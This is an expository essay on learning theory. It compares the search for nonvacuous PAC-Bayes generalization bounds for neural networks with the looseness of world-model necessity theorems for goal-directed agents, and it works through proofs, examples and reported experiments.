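# What the Search for Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds Teaches about World-Model Necessity Theorems

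## What generalization bounds and world-model necessity theorems claim, and when a bound is vacuous

A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much worse a trained machine-learning model does on new data than on its training data, with a stated confidence. For a long time, most bounds for deep neural networks were vacuous, meaning that they ruled nothing out. A typical one allowed an error rate far above 100%. Since 2017, researchers have found several ways to compute nonvacuous bounds for real networks.

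World-model necessity theorems are a newer kind of result about agents, which are systems that pick actions in pursuit of goals. They establish that the behaviour of any agent competent at enough goals must contain an accurate model of the agent's environment. They also put an upper limit on the model's error, and, as with generalization bounds, this limit can be too high to rule anything out. Whether the methods that made generalization bounds informative could do the same for world-model bounds depends on how alike the two kinds of theorem are.

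### Training error, test error and the gap between them

CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset, contains 60,000 pictures in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. A learning algorithm receives 50,000 of them with their labels and returns a classifier, a function from pictures to classes. The classifier's training error is the fraction of those 50,000 pictures it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new picture wrong. Researchers don't know the full distribution the pictures come from, so they can't compute the true error. They estimate it with the test error, the fraction the classifier gets wrong among the 10,000 pictures held back from training. The generalization gap is the true error minus the training error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that all of this assumes old and new pictures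 are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

If someone fixed a classifier before seeing any data, its training error would be an average over 50,000 independent trials and would lie close to its true error. The trouble is that the algorithm picks the classifier after seeing the data. Among a great many candidates, some will fit the training pictures by luck, and the algorithm looks for good fit. A classical bound therefore has to hold for every candidate at once, and the price is a term that grows with the logarithm of how many there are. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give the simplest version. With probability at least 1 − η over the draw of m training examples,

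true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/η)) / 2m )

where H, the hypothesis class, is the set of classifiers the algorithm could return and |H| is its size.

For a real network, the second term is enormous. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with 1,649,402 weights trained on CIFAR-10. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, there are at most 2 to the power 52.8 million such networks, and ln|H| is about 36.6 million. Dividing by 2m = 100,000 gives 366, whose square root is about 19.1, so the bound allows an error rate of 1,900%. Asking for 95% confidence adds only 3 to the 36.6 million, which has a negligible effect. The network, trained without the usual methods for preventing overfitting, had a training error of zero and a test error of 14.25%.

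In the same formula, the second term would fall below 1 only if the training set exceeded 18 million pictures or the whole network fit into about 144,000 bits, which is less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

Cleverer measures of the size of a class do not help much. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, derives a VC dimension of at most order W log W for a simple type of network with W weights, and concludes that the resulting bound is useful only when there are at least about as many examples as weights. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) reports that on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 72 units in a fully connected first layer are already enough to make the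 bound vacuous.

### Networks that fit random labels

The counting may be too crude, because training might reach only a small part of the class, and a bound for that part could be good. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and training the same networks with the same optimizer and settings. If training could reach only simple classifiers, it should have failed to fit these labels.

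The network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels, just as it had on the true ones. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels but 9.78% after training on random ones, about what guessing among ten classes gives. On ImageNet, with over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger network still fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Replacing the pictures with noise made no difference to the fit. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2m + d weights can reproduce any labelling of m points in d dimensions, so memorizing a dataset takes relatively few weights.

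Some bounds depend only on the class of networks, the number of examples and the training error. These are the same whether the network is trained on true or random labels, so such a bound has the same value in both cases. With random labels, every classifier has a true error of 90%, so a valid bound must be at least 90%. The bound is then at least 90% on the true labels too, where the network errs about 14% of the time. Better counting of the class cannot fix this, and neither can an analysis of the training algorithm that ignores the labels, such as uniform stability, which measures how much the result changes when one example changes.

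The classical theorems are still true. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, a guarantee that covers every possible distribution requires a simple class, but a network from a complex class may still do well on the distributions that occur. The experiment rules out using the simplicity of the class to explain why these networks generalize. An informative bound has to use something about the particular trained network or about the data.

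### Agents, goals and the bound on the model's error

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the necessity theorem that matters most here. Its environment has a finite set of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities p, each giving the chance that a particular action taken in one state leads to a particular next state. These probabilities never change, the agent sees the state in full, and it can get from any state to any other.

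*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a small example with five positions in a row and two actions, "left" and "right". Each action moves the agent one position with some fixed probability and otherwise leaves it where it was. Stepping off either end puts the agent back in the middle. A world model of this environment is a table of 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 estimated probabilities, one for each combination of position, action and next position. The true value is zero for 30 of them. This sense of "world model" is narrower than some, because the model has to predict what actions do. A representation of the current state alone, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, does not count.

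Goals are built from sub-goals, each of which requires a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal puts several sub-goals in order, and a composite goal joins sequential goals with "or". The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. Richens and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot that must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal joins two sequences of three sub-goals with "or", so its depth is 3.

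The failure rate δ measures an agent's competence relative to the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 achieves it with probability at least 0.6. An agent that succeeds one time in a thousand therefore has a failure rate of zero if no policy can do better.

Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues then runs as follows. Take a deterministic agent whose failure rate is at most δ on every goal of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1. Its policy, the rule that maps histories and goals to actions, fixes an estimate p̂ of every transition probability, with

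|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

The proof obtains p̂ by offering the agent choices between incompatible outcomes and recording what it picks. Testing a transition N times takes a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, so the bound can also be written as √( p(1−p) / (N(1−δ)) ). For a flawless agent (δ = 0), this is the standard deviation of the success frequency in N independent trials. With p = 1/2 and goals of depth 101 (N = 50), a flawless agent's model errs by at most about 0.07, and the model of an agent with δ = 0.9 errs by at most about 0.22.

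*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, summarizes the result as an error of order 1/√n, "even for agents that usually fail". The rate is right, but the constant matters for any actual agent. With δ = 0.9 the agent needs ten times as many attempts for the same accuracy, and with δ = 0.99 it needs a hundred times as many. Later theorems relax the assumptions. Cifuentes covers agents that randomize and agents that see only part of the state, while Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, starts from average performance instead of the worst case.

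### Two baselines for a vacuous world-model bound

A bound is vacuous when it is no better than what we already know without it, and this baseline depends on the quantity being bounded. For classification error, the usual baseline is 100%, and *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) gives an error "less than 200%" as an example of a meaningless guarantee. With ten equally common classes, 90% is a fairer baseline because random guessing achieves it. For language models, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) compares bounds with random guessing over the vocabulary, which has a loss of log₂V bits per token for a vocabulary of V tokens, or about 15 bits when V is 32,000.

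Sterkenburg and colleagues use "vacuous" more broadly. A network that fits noisy labels perfectly has a generalization gap at least as large as the noise rate, however much data there is, and they call bounds on such a gap vacuous. Under the definition above, these bounds need not be vacuous. If one label in ten were noise, a guarantee of at most 15% error would still be far better than guessing.

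As a baseline, guessing 1/2 for a single transition probability gives an error of at most 1/2. The bound in Theorem 1 is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/(2√(N(1−δ))), so it is below 1/2 for every p exactly when N(1−δ) is greater than 1. This requires at least two attempts for a flawless agent and more than 100 for an agent with δ = 0.99, which corresponds to a goal depth above 201.

Averaging the error over all next states can make a useless table of transition probabilities look accurate. Suppose someone estimates every transition probability as zero, which rules out every next state. For a given state and action, the true probabilities sum to 1, so the errors also sum to 1, and the average error over |S| next states is exactly 1/|S|. With 20 states that is 0.05. Richens and colleagues tested their method in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state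 has at most five possible results. Guessing 1/20 everywhere would do worse there, with an average error of at least 0.075.

If an action has at most k possible results, the average of Theorem 1's bound over next states is largest when the k results are equally likely, and it then equals (1/|S|) × √((k−1)/(N(1−δ))). The bound is therefore certain to beat the all-zero table's average error of 1/|S| once N(1−δ) is greater than k − 1. With five possible results, a flawless agent (δ = 0) needs five attempts, a goal depth of 11. An agent with δ = 0.9 needs more than 40 attempts, a depth above 81.

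A bound can be vacuous because its proof is loose or because the property it is meant to guarantee is absent. At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, and Richens and colleagues showed separately that no better proof exists for the simplest such agents, those that care only about the next step. Where all actions in a state have the same effects, every choice is optimal for a one-step goal, so the choices carry no information about those effects. These agents show that the worst case occurs, as networks trained on random labels do for generalization.

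The formula also fails as δ approaches 1, which may be the more serious limit in practice. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any non-optimal deterministic agent whose choice depends only on the current state and the goal, and any δ below 1, there is some depth at which the agent exceeds that failure rate on some goal. A useful δ can still hold up to a fixed depth, but one cannot make the bound small by increasing n while keeping δ fixed, as one might hope from the formula.

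### How far the two kinds of bound correspond

| Generalization bound | World-model necessity theorem | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis class: all classifiers that training could return | Goal class: all goals up to depth n | The theorem covers every member, including the worst |
| Sample size m | Goal depth n | The bound shrinks like 1/√m or 1/√n |
| Training error | Failure rate δ | A larger value loosens the bound |
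| Test error | Model error, the distance between p̂ and p | The quantity that the bound limits |

The pairing is useful for finding counterparts of the tightening methods, but it fails in several places. A generalization bound holds with probability 1 − η, so it can fail on an unlucky training sample. Theorem 1 involves no sample or confidence level and holds for every agent that meets its premise. The N attempts are part of the goal given to the agent and need not be carried out, so a larger N makes the goal more demanding but doesn't add data.

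Enlarging the hypothesis class weakens a generalization bound, whereas enlarging the goal class can only strengthen a necessity theorem's conclusion, because the premise about the agent is then stronger, though keeping δ low over more goals is harder. Anyone can compute a network's training error, but δ compares the agent's success probability with the best achievable one, and calculating the latter usually requires already knowing the transition probabilities.

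The most important difference for judging a bound is whether anyone can check it. The 10,000 held-out pictures are enough to do this for the CIFAR-10 network above. Nobody used them to choose the classifier, so |H| is 1 in the formula of Lotfi and colleagues, and with 95% confidence the true error is at most 14.25% plus 1.2 points, or about 15.5%. Such checks show how loose a theoretical bound is. Dziugaite and Roy obtained a bound of 16–22% on a two-class version of MNIST using PAC-Bayes, a type of bound that applies to randomized networks, and could compare it with roughly 3% from held-out data.

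Model error has no such general check. Richens and colleagues could measure it because they had generated the environment and knew all 2,000 transition probabilities. Someone who can repeat the same action in the same state many times can also estimate p by counting outcomes, but then has little need of the theorem. Neither is possible for an agent on the open web, so nobody can measure how far its model's true error lies below the bound.

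## How the world-model bound is proved, and how it compares with measured error

When nobody can measure an agent's true model error, the proof of Theorem 1 is the natural place to look for looseness in the bound. Any step that replaces an exact quantity with a cruder one widens the gap between the bound and the true error. The experiment by Richens and colleagues also provides a measured error to compare with the bound.

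### An either-or goal built from repeated attempts

In the same row of five positions, let p be the probability that the action "right" moves the agent from the middle position to its neighbour. The proof estimates p from the agent's behaviour by using an either-or goal about N attempts at this move. If the agent opens with "left", it succeeds when at most k of the attempts work, and if it opens with "right", it succeeds when more than k do. The opening move only commits the agent to one of these two outcomes and doesn't count as an attempt.

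The goal has depth 2N + 1, with one sub-goal for the opening move and two for each of the N attempts. In each attempt, the agent must first be in the middle and take "right", and must then either land in the neighbouring position or fail to. Written out in full, the goal consists of 2^N sequences joined by "or", one for each possible order of successes and failures. For N = 50, that is more than a quadrillion sequences.

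The next step in the proof is to find the best success probability any policy can reach. After an attempt the agent may be somewhere else, but it has no deadline for getting back to the middle. Some route back always has a positive chance of working, and the agent can keep trying until one does, so it returns with probability 1. To show that no policy can do better, Richens and colleagues imagine an extra action that carries the agent straight back from anywhere. Adding an action cannot lower the best achievable probability, and each attempt still works with probability p. The number of successes, X, therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The best achievable success probability depends on the environment only through p, and is P(X ≤ k) after opening with "left" and P(X > k) after opening with "right".

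Cifuentes points out that this goal demands little after the first move. An agent that wanders at random eventually gets back to the middle, so an agent that cannot see where it is can do as well as any other. The goal only tests whether the agent can judge, at the start, which of two events is more likely. Cifuentes adds that penalizing slowness might make the theorem false for agents with limited sight.

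### The switch point

The two probabilities add up to 1, so a flawless agent opens with the move that has the larger probability. Here are the values for p = 0.3 and N = 10, with the first moves available to a flawless agent and to an agent with δ = 0.5.

| k | P(X ≤ k), open with "left" | P(X > k), open with "right" | Flawless agent | Agent with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | right | right |
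| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | right | either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | left | either |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | left | left |

The last column comes from the definition of the failure rate. Suppose an agent opens with "left". Its chance of success is then at most P(X ≤ k), while the best policy's chance is at least P(X > k). If its failure rate is at most δ, it follows that

P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X > k)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged if it opens with "right".

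Now let k rise from 0 to N. At k = N, more than N successes in N attempts is impossible, so any agent with δ below 1 must open with "left". There is therefore a smallest k at which it does so, and this is the switch point k\*. At k\* the agent preferred "at most k\*". At k\* − 1 it preferred "more than k\* − 1", which is the same as "at least k\*". Because the two probabilities sum to 1 each time, a line of algebra turns these choices into

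P(X ≤ k\*) ≥ (1−δ)/(2−δ)  and  P(X ≥ k\*) ≥ (1−δ)/(2−δ).

If the agent already opens with "left" at k = 0, the inequality on the right holds anyway, since X is never negative.

For a flawless agent (δ = 0), both right-hand sides are 1/2, so k\* is a median of X. A larger δ allows k\* to lie further from the median. With δ = 0.9, the probabilities that X is at most k\* and that X is at least k\* must each still be at least 1/11, and with δ = 0.99, at least 1/101.

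The estimate of p is k\*/N. In the example, a flawless agent switches at 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 may switch at 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

The estimated probability of a rare transition can be zero. If p = 0.01 and N = 50, the chance of no success in 50 attempts is about 0.61, so a flawless agent opens with "left" at k = 0 and the estimate is zero. With 50 attempts, the estimate is zero for every transition whose probability is below about 1.4%. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with a limited goal depth need only a sparse model covering the more common transitions.

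Both inequalities hold at any k where the agent opens with "right" at k − 1 and "left" at k. A binary search finds such a k, so there is no need to ask the agent every question. For N = 100, the search takes seven questions per transition.

The argument requires a deterministic agent. As Cifuentes points out, an agent that can randomize could toss a fair coin at every k. It would succeed half the time whatever p is, so its failure rate on these goals would never exceed 1/2, yet its choices would carry no information about p. This is why the theorem for randomizing agents requires δ below 1/2, whereas the choices of a deterministic agent with δ = 0.9 still reveal something about p.

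### From the switch point to the formula

The remaining step turns a statement about tails into a bound on the distance between k\*/N and p. Richens and colleagues use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any random quantity with a finite variance. The chance that the quantity lands t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same limit applies below the mean.

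X has mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1−p)). Let k\* lie t standard deviations above the mean. The tail from k\* upwards must hold at least (1−δ)/(2−δ), and Chebyshev lets it hold at most 1/(1 + t²). Both can be true only if t² ≤ 1/(1−δ). The same reasoning covers a k\* below the mean, so

|k\* − Np| ≤ √( Np(1−p) / (1−δ) ).

Dividing by N gives the bound in Theorem 1, √(p(1−p)/(N(1−δ))). In the example with p = 0.3 and N = 10, the bound allows an error of 0.20 for an agent with δ = 0.5, although the two inequalities allow only 0.1.

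For competent agents Richens and colleagues also give a sharper estimate. When N is large, the distribution of X is close to a normal curve, and the Berry–Esseen theorem limits how far apart the two can be. Near its centre the normal curve is almost straight, so a small δ can move k\* only a little. With (k\* − 1/2)/N as the estimate, the result is approximately

|p̂ − p| ≤ δ √( πp(1−p) / 8N ) + (1/2 + √(2π)) / N

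which is where the rate O(δ/√n) + O(1/n) comes from. It requires δ² to be much smaller than 1 and Np(1−p) to be much larger than 1. For p = 1/2, N = 500 and δ = 0.1 it gives about 0.007, while the general formula gives 0.024.

With δ = 0, only the 1/N term remains. This also follows from the fact that a median of X lies within 1 of the mean Np, so a flawless agent's estimate k\*/N is off by at most 1/N. For N = 50 that is 0.02, compared with 0.07 from the general formula. The general formula's 1/√N rate for flawless agents therefore comes from using Chebyshev's inequality in the proof. For a fixed δ above zero, the error can actually shrink as slowly as 1/√N, at least with these goals, because the agent may switch a fixed number of standard deviations away from the mean.

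### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

The formula breaks down for one-step agents, and Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues shows that no better formula exists for them. The theorem concerns myopic goals, which an agent achieves if the next state belongs to a chosen set. An optimal myopic agent takes the action most likely to lead into that set. Even if an agent does this for every possible set, its policy yields no bound on the error in any transition probability beyond the trivial bound of 1.

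The proof relies on the environments mentioned earlier, in which all actions have the same effects. The agent's choices are compatible with any such environment, and the probability of reaching a given state, which is the same for every action, could be anything from 0 to 1.

A one-step goal makes the agent compare one action with another, so its choices can at best rank the actions. The longer either-or goal in the proof of Theorem 1 makes the agent compare the chance that an attempt works with the chance that the same attempt fails. A single attempt, which takes a goal of depth 3, is enough to reveal whether p is above 1/2, even in environments where the actions are all alike.

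The distinction is easy to miss because papers count depth differently. Nayebi describes goals with n = 1 as purely myopic, but in that paper n is the number of attempts, so a flawless agent with n = 1 still has to know whether each probability is above or below 1/2, though it does not need an accurate model.

Nayebi connects the point to the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But according to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that minimizes the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy. A policy that takes the same action in every state is deterministic, but it is hard to call it a model of anything.

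### The experiment

Richens and colleagues trained agents in their random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, using experience collected by a random policy. They used eleven training sizes between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each. Every agent learned a table of transition probabilities from its experience and used it to plan. The agents therefore had world models by construction, and the experiment tested whether those models could be recovered from behaviour alone.

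The recovery uses a simpler procedure than the one in the proof. It asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose the agent's own estimate of p is 0.2, and one option is 100 failures in a row, which has probability 0.8^100. The agent prefers a run of k successes as long as 0.2^k is larger, which is true up to k = 13, and it switches at 14. Using the midpoint, 13.5, and solving x^13.5 = (1−x)^100 gives a recovered estimate of x ≈ 0.197.

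Each of these goals joins only two sequences instead of 2^N, and Cifuentes later proved that for goals of this kind the error shrinks like (log n)/n if δ is below 1/2. But the agent would almost never achieve them. In the example, the best option at the switch succeeds about once in five billion tries, whereas in the proof of Theorem 1 the better option always succeeds with probability at least 1/2. A failure rate on such goals is a ratio between two tiny probabilities, so nobody could estimate it by watching the agent succeed or fail.

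Gaps in the agent's knowledge can also make it fail badly on these goals. Suppose a transition has probability 0.1 but never occurred in training, so the agent's table lists it as zero. Given a choice between the transition occurring on one try and failing to occur on 100 tries in a row, the agent chooses the 100 failures. Its chance of achieving the goal is then about 0.00003 instead of the possible 0.1, a failure rate of 0.9997. Richens and colleagues found a worst-case failure rate of 1 at every training size and depth they tried. With δ = 1, the formula in Theorem 1 divides by zero, so the theorem gave no bound for any of these agents.

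The recovered tables were still fairly accurate. The mean errors below are for five of the eleven training sizes and three settings of N_depth, which limits goal depth.

| Training steps | N_depth = 10 | N_depth = 100 | N_depth = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.106 | 0.104 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

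Whether a mean error of 0.05 is good depends on which entries were averaged. Richens and colleagues write that they averaged over all state-action-outcome tuples. There are 2,000 of these, and at least 1,500 have a true probability of zero, since no action in any state has more than five possible outcomes. If the mean includes all of them, a table of all zeros has a mean error of 0.05, and at N_depth = 100 the agents trained for up to 4,000 steps did worse than that.

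The reported error is evidence against that reading. At N_depth = 600, the recovered probabilities should be very close to the agent's own. For a given state and action, the agent's probabilities and the true ones each sum to 1, so the absolute differences between them add up to at most 2. The average error over 20 next states therefore cannot be much above 0.1, but the reported value for 500 training steps is 0.155.

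The reported error of 0.031 fits an average over only the possible next states, at most five for each state and action, much better than an average over all 20 states. With 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. If it estimates a probability of 1/5 by counting, it will typically be off by about 0.03. Averaged over all 20 next states, the same errors would come to about 0.008.

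If the average covers only the possible next states, the all-zero table has an error of at least 0.2, and every group of agents beat it. A stronger baseline is a table that assigns 1/5 to each of the five possible next states, which requires knowing which states those are. If every combination of five probabilities was equally likely when Richens and colleagues generated the environment, this table's average error would be 0.13. That is lower than the error for agents with 500 steps at any depth, but higher than the error for agents with 1,000 steps at N_depth = 100.

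Increasing the goal depth N_depth from 100 to 600 changed the error by at most 0.002, although under the formula, with δ held fixed, it should have fallen by more than half. Training on twenty times as many steps cut the error at N_depth = 100 by a factor of 4.9, close to the √20 ≈ 4.5 expected from estimating frequencies with twenty times the data.

A remark by Richens and colleagues elsewhere in the paper probably explains this. The proof also works if δ compares the agent with the best policy according to its own model, and then the procedure recovers that model. The agents in the experiment planned optimally on their own tables, so their failure rate in this sense was zero, however badly they did in the real environment. Deep goals recover the agent's table almost perfectly, and the remaining error comes from inaccuracies in that table.

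Richens and colleagues conclude more broadly that a world model can be recovered as long as the agent's average failure rate on deep goals is fairly low. They found that the error in the recovered model fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. This is good evidence about agents that plan on an explicit table, but much weaker evidence about agents that don't, since their choices need not be consistent with any single table.

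Lu and colleagues ran a similar experiment, also with 20 states and 5 actions, and compared the theorem's bound with the error on selected transitions. At a goal depth of 100, the bound from Theorem 1 was 5.31%, and their own bound, which stays close to the measured error, was 0.67%. They kept only transitions that passed a test against the true probabilities, so the eightfold gap applies only to the parts of the environment that the agent knew well. On transitions that failed the test, the error stayed high however deep the goals were.

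### Where the slack comes from

The proof and the experiment point to four places where the bound gives away accuracy.

- The failure rate δ is a worst case over goals. Each agent in the experiment had an average failure rate of 0.04 at some depth, and putting δ = 0.04 into the formula would raise the bound by only 2% compared with a flawless agent. The theorem uses the largest failure rate instead, which was 1. Nayebi's version of the theorem uses an average.

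- Chebyshev's inequality covers every distribution with a given mean and variance, including ones with much heavier tails than the binomial. For δ = 0.99 it lets the switch point lie ten standard deviations from the mean. On a normal curve, a tail that holds 1/101 of the probability starts only 2.3 standard deviations out. Evaluating the two inequalities exactly removes this loss.

- One δ has to serve for all transitions. Suppose an agent has a single wrong entry in its table, 0.6 where the true probability is 0.5, and knows the other 1,999 probabilities exactly. With N = 100 and k = 59 it opens with "more than 59 successes", which has a probability of 0.028, when the alternative has 0.972. Its failure rate is therefore 0.97, and the bound for the wrong entry is 0.29, about three times the true error. The bounds for all the correct entries are also almost six times as large as a flawless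 agent's. With N = 600 the same mistake pushes δ so close to 1 that the bound for the wrong entry is about 27. Lu and colleagues avoid this by certifying transitions one at a time.

- The theorem assumes competence on far more goals than the proof uses. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions and N = 50, the proof needs 50 goals for each transition, or 100,000 in all. The class of all goals up to the corresponding depth of 101 is, by Cifuentes's count, of the order of 2 to the power 2^10,100. Since δ is the largest failure rate over the class, every additional goal can only raise it. An agent could fail completely on everything outside the 100,000 and the proof would go through unchanged, with δ measured on those goals alone. Even among the 50 goals for a given transition, the two inequalities depend on the agent's failure rate at only two, the ones with k = k\* − 1 and k = k\*.

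## Evaluating the bound exactly and optimizing it

Chebyshev's inequality is the easiest source of slack to remove from the world-model bound, because it replaces a sum of binomial probabilities that a computer can calculate directly. The first informative bounds for modern neural networks came from similar work. Researchers started from PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to randomized classifiers, calculated them numerically where others had used a convenient formula, and searched for the version with the lowest value.

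### The PAC-Bayes theorem

A randomized classifier is a probability distribution Q over networks that share an architecture but differ in their weights. For each new picture it draws a fresh network from Q and returns that network's answer. Its training error ê(Q) is the average training error of the networks in Q, and its true error e(Q) is the average of their true errors. The theorem also needs a second distribution P, the prior, which the researcher must fix without looking at the training examples. In the form that Dziugaite and Roy use, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of m training examples, every Q satisfies

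kl(ê(Q) ‖ e(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/η) ) / (m − 1)

On the left, kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) measures how poorly a coin with probability p of heads fits a fraction q of heads. It is zero when q = p and grows as the two move apart. The inequality therefore limits how far the true error can be from the training error.

On the right, KL(Q‖P) loosens the bound according to how far learning from the data has moved Q from P. It is the average, over networks drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each network is under Q than under P. Suppose one network in a million drawn from P does well on the training data, and Q is P restricted to those networks. Then KL(Q‖P) is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, however many weights the networks have. If P spreads its probability evenly over a finite class H and Q picks out a single classifier, KL(Q‖P) is ln|H|, the same term as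 in the counting bound. The remaining term, ln(m/η), accounts for the confidence level and is small. With 55,000 examples and η = 0.025, it is 14.6.

Because the inequality holds simultaneously for every distribution Q, a researcher may look at the data, try millions of distributions and report the one with the lowest bound.

### Inverting kl instead of relaxing it

The theorem limits kl, so one more step is necessary to get a limit on the true error. If c is the right-hand side, the bound is the largest p for which kl(ê(Q)‖p) is at most c. No simple formula gives this p, but Newton's method finds it in a few steps. Many papers take a shortcut. Since kl(q‖p) is never less than 2(q−p)², the true error is at most

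ê(Q) + √(c/2).

The square-root shortcut is a good approximation when the training error is near 50% and a bad one when it is near zero. With zero training error and c = 0.02, the shortcut gives 10%, whereas inverting kl gives 2%. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, attributes the difference to variance. A classifier that rarely errs makes nearly the same number of errors on every sample, but the shortcut allows for as much variation as a fair coin has.

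The same loss occurs in the simplest bound, for a fixed classifier on held-out examples. Langford considers a classifier with 38 errors on 100 test examples. With η = 0.1, the square-root formula places the true error between 0.26 and 0.50, while the exact binomial calculation places it between 0.30 and 0.47. For the CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 14.25%, the exact calculation cuts the margin from 1.2 points to about 0.6.

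Langford also warns against a popular approximation that can err in the other direction, by being too optimistic. It treats the number of errors as normally distributed. If a classifier makes no errors on the test set, this method gives a confidence interval of zero width, even though a finite sample can't prove that the classifier is perfect. The exact calculation is never too optimistic in this way.

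### Searching for the best distribution of weights

The search for a good Q began in 2001 with *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, in which Langford and Caruana trained networks with two hidden units on 100 artificial examples and on 200 records from a census dataset. For each weight, they found how much random noise would lower training accuracy by a fixed amount (5 points on the artificial data, 1 point on the census data) while the other weights stayed unchanged. They then scaled all the noise levels down together until adding noise to every weight at once lowered accuracy by only that amount, and used the result as Q. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise adds little to KL(Q‖P).

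The bounds were informative and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best conventional bound for the same networks without noise. When Langford and Caruana varied the amount of noise, more noise always lowered KL(Q‖P) but raised the training error, so the bound was lowest at a moderate amount.

Testing one weight at a time does not work for large networks, because most single weights have almost no effect on the training error. Dziugaite and Roy instead minimized the bound itself by gradient descent. They turned MNIST into a two-class problem (digits 0–4 against 5–9) and trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images until the networks made almost no training errors. Q was a normal distribution with a separate mean and variance for each weight. P was a normal distribution centred on the network's random initial weights, with one variance λ for all weights. A weight adds nothing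 to KL(Q‖P) if its mean stays at its initial value and its variance equals λ.

Starting from the trained weights, Dziugaite and Roy adjusted the means, the variances and λ for 200,000 steps. Because they tuned λ after seeing the data, they had to account for the choice by restricting λ to a fixed grid of values, which added about 12 to the numerator of the bound. Centring P on the initial weights instead of zero made the bounds much better. Swapping two hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged, so there are equally good weights in many distant places, and training usually ends at weights close to where it began.

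They used the square-root formula during the search because the exact bound stays near 100% when c is large and so provides no useful gradient. They inverted kl only to compute the final figures, which hold with probability 0.965.

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL(Q‖P) | Test error, trained network | Test error, randomized network | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
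| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 135% |

For the first network, the square-root formula would have given about 24.5% instead of 16.1%. Optimizing Q mattered far more than evaluating the bound exactly. Counting 32-bit weights adds 22 to the numerator per weight, while the optimized Q adds 0.011. On random labels, KL(Q‖P) is 39 times as large and the bound is vacuous, as any valid bound must be in that case.

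The bounds on true labels are still about five to six times the randomized networks' test errors. Nearly all of the excess comes from KL(Q‖P). If the KL were zero and the training error stayed at 2.8%, the bound for the first network would be about 3.4%.

The guarantee also covers only the randomized network, not the trained network that someone would use. A limit on the average error over Q is compatible with any error for one particular network, because a single network has probability zero under a continuous distribution. This is true even though the trained weights lie closer to the centre of Q than a typical draw. Shrinking Q to a single point does not help, since KL(Q‖P) then becomes infinite.

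Dziugaite and Roy also computed a bound based on the size of the network's weights. Many theorists believed that bounds of this kind explained generalization at least qualitatively. The bound became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data. Only very strong regularization towards small weights kept it below 100%, and even then it guaranteed no lower error than guessing between the two classes.

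### The exact inequalities for a world model

A world-model bound can be evaluated numerically, just as kl can be inverted numerically. Instead of using Chebyshev's inequality, a computer can list the switch points k\* for which P(X ≤ k\*) and P(X ≥ k\*) are both at least (1−δ)/(2−δ), as the proof of Theorem 1 requires.

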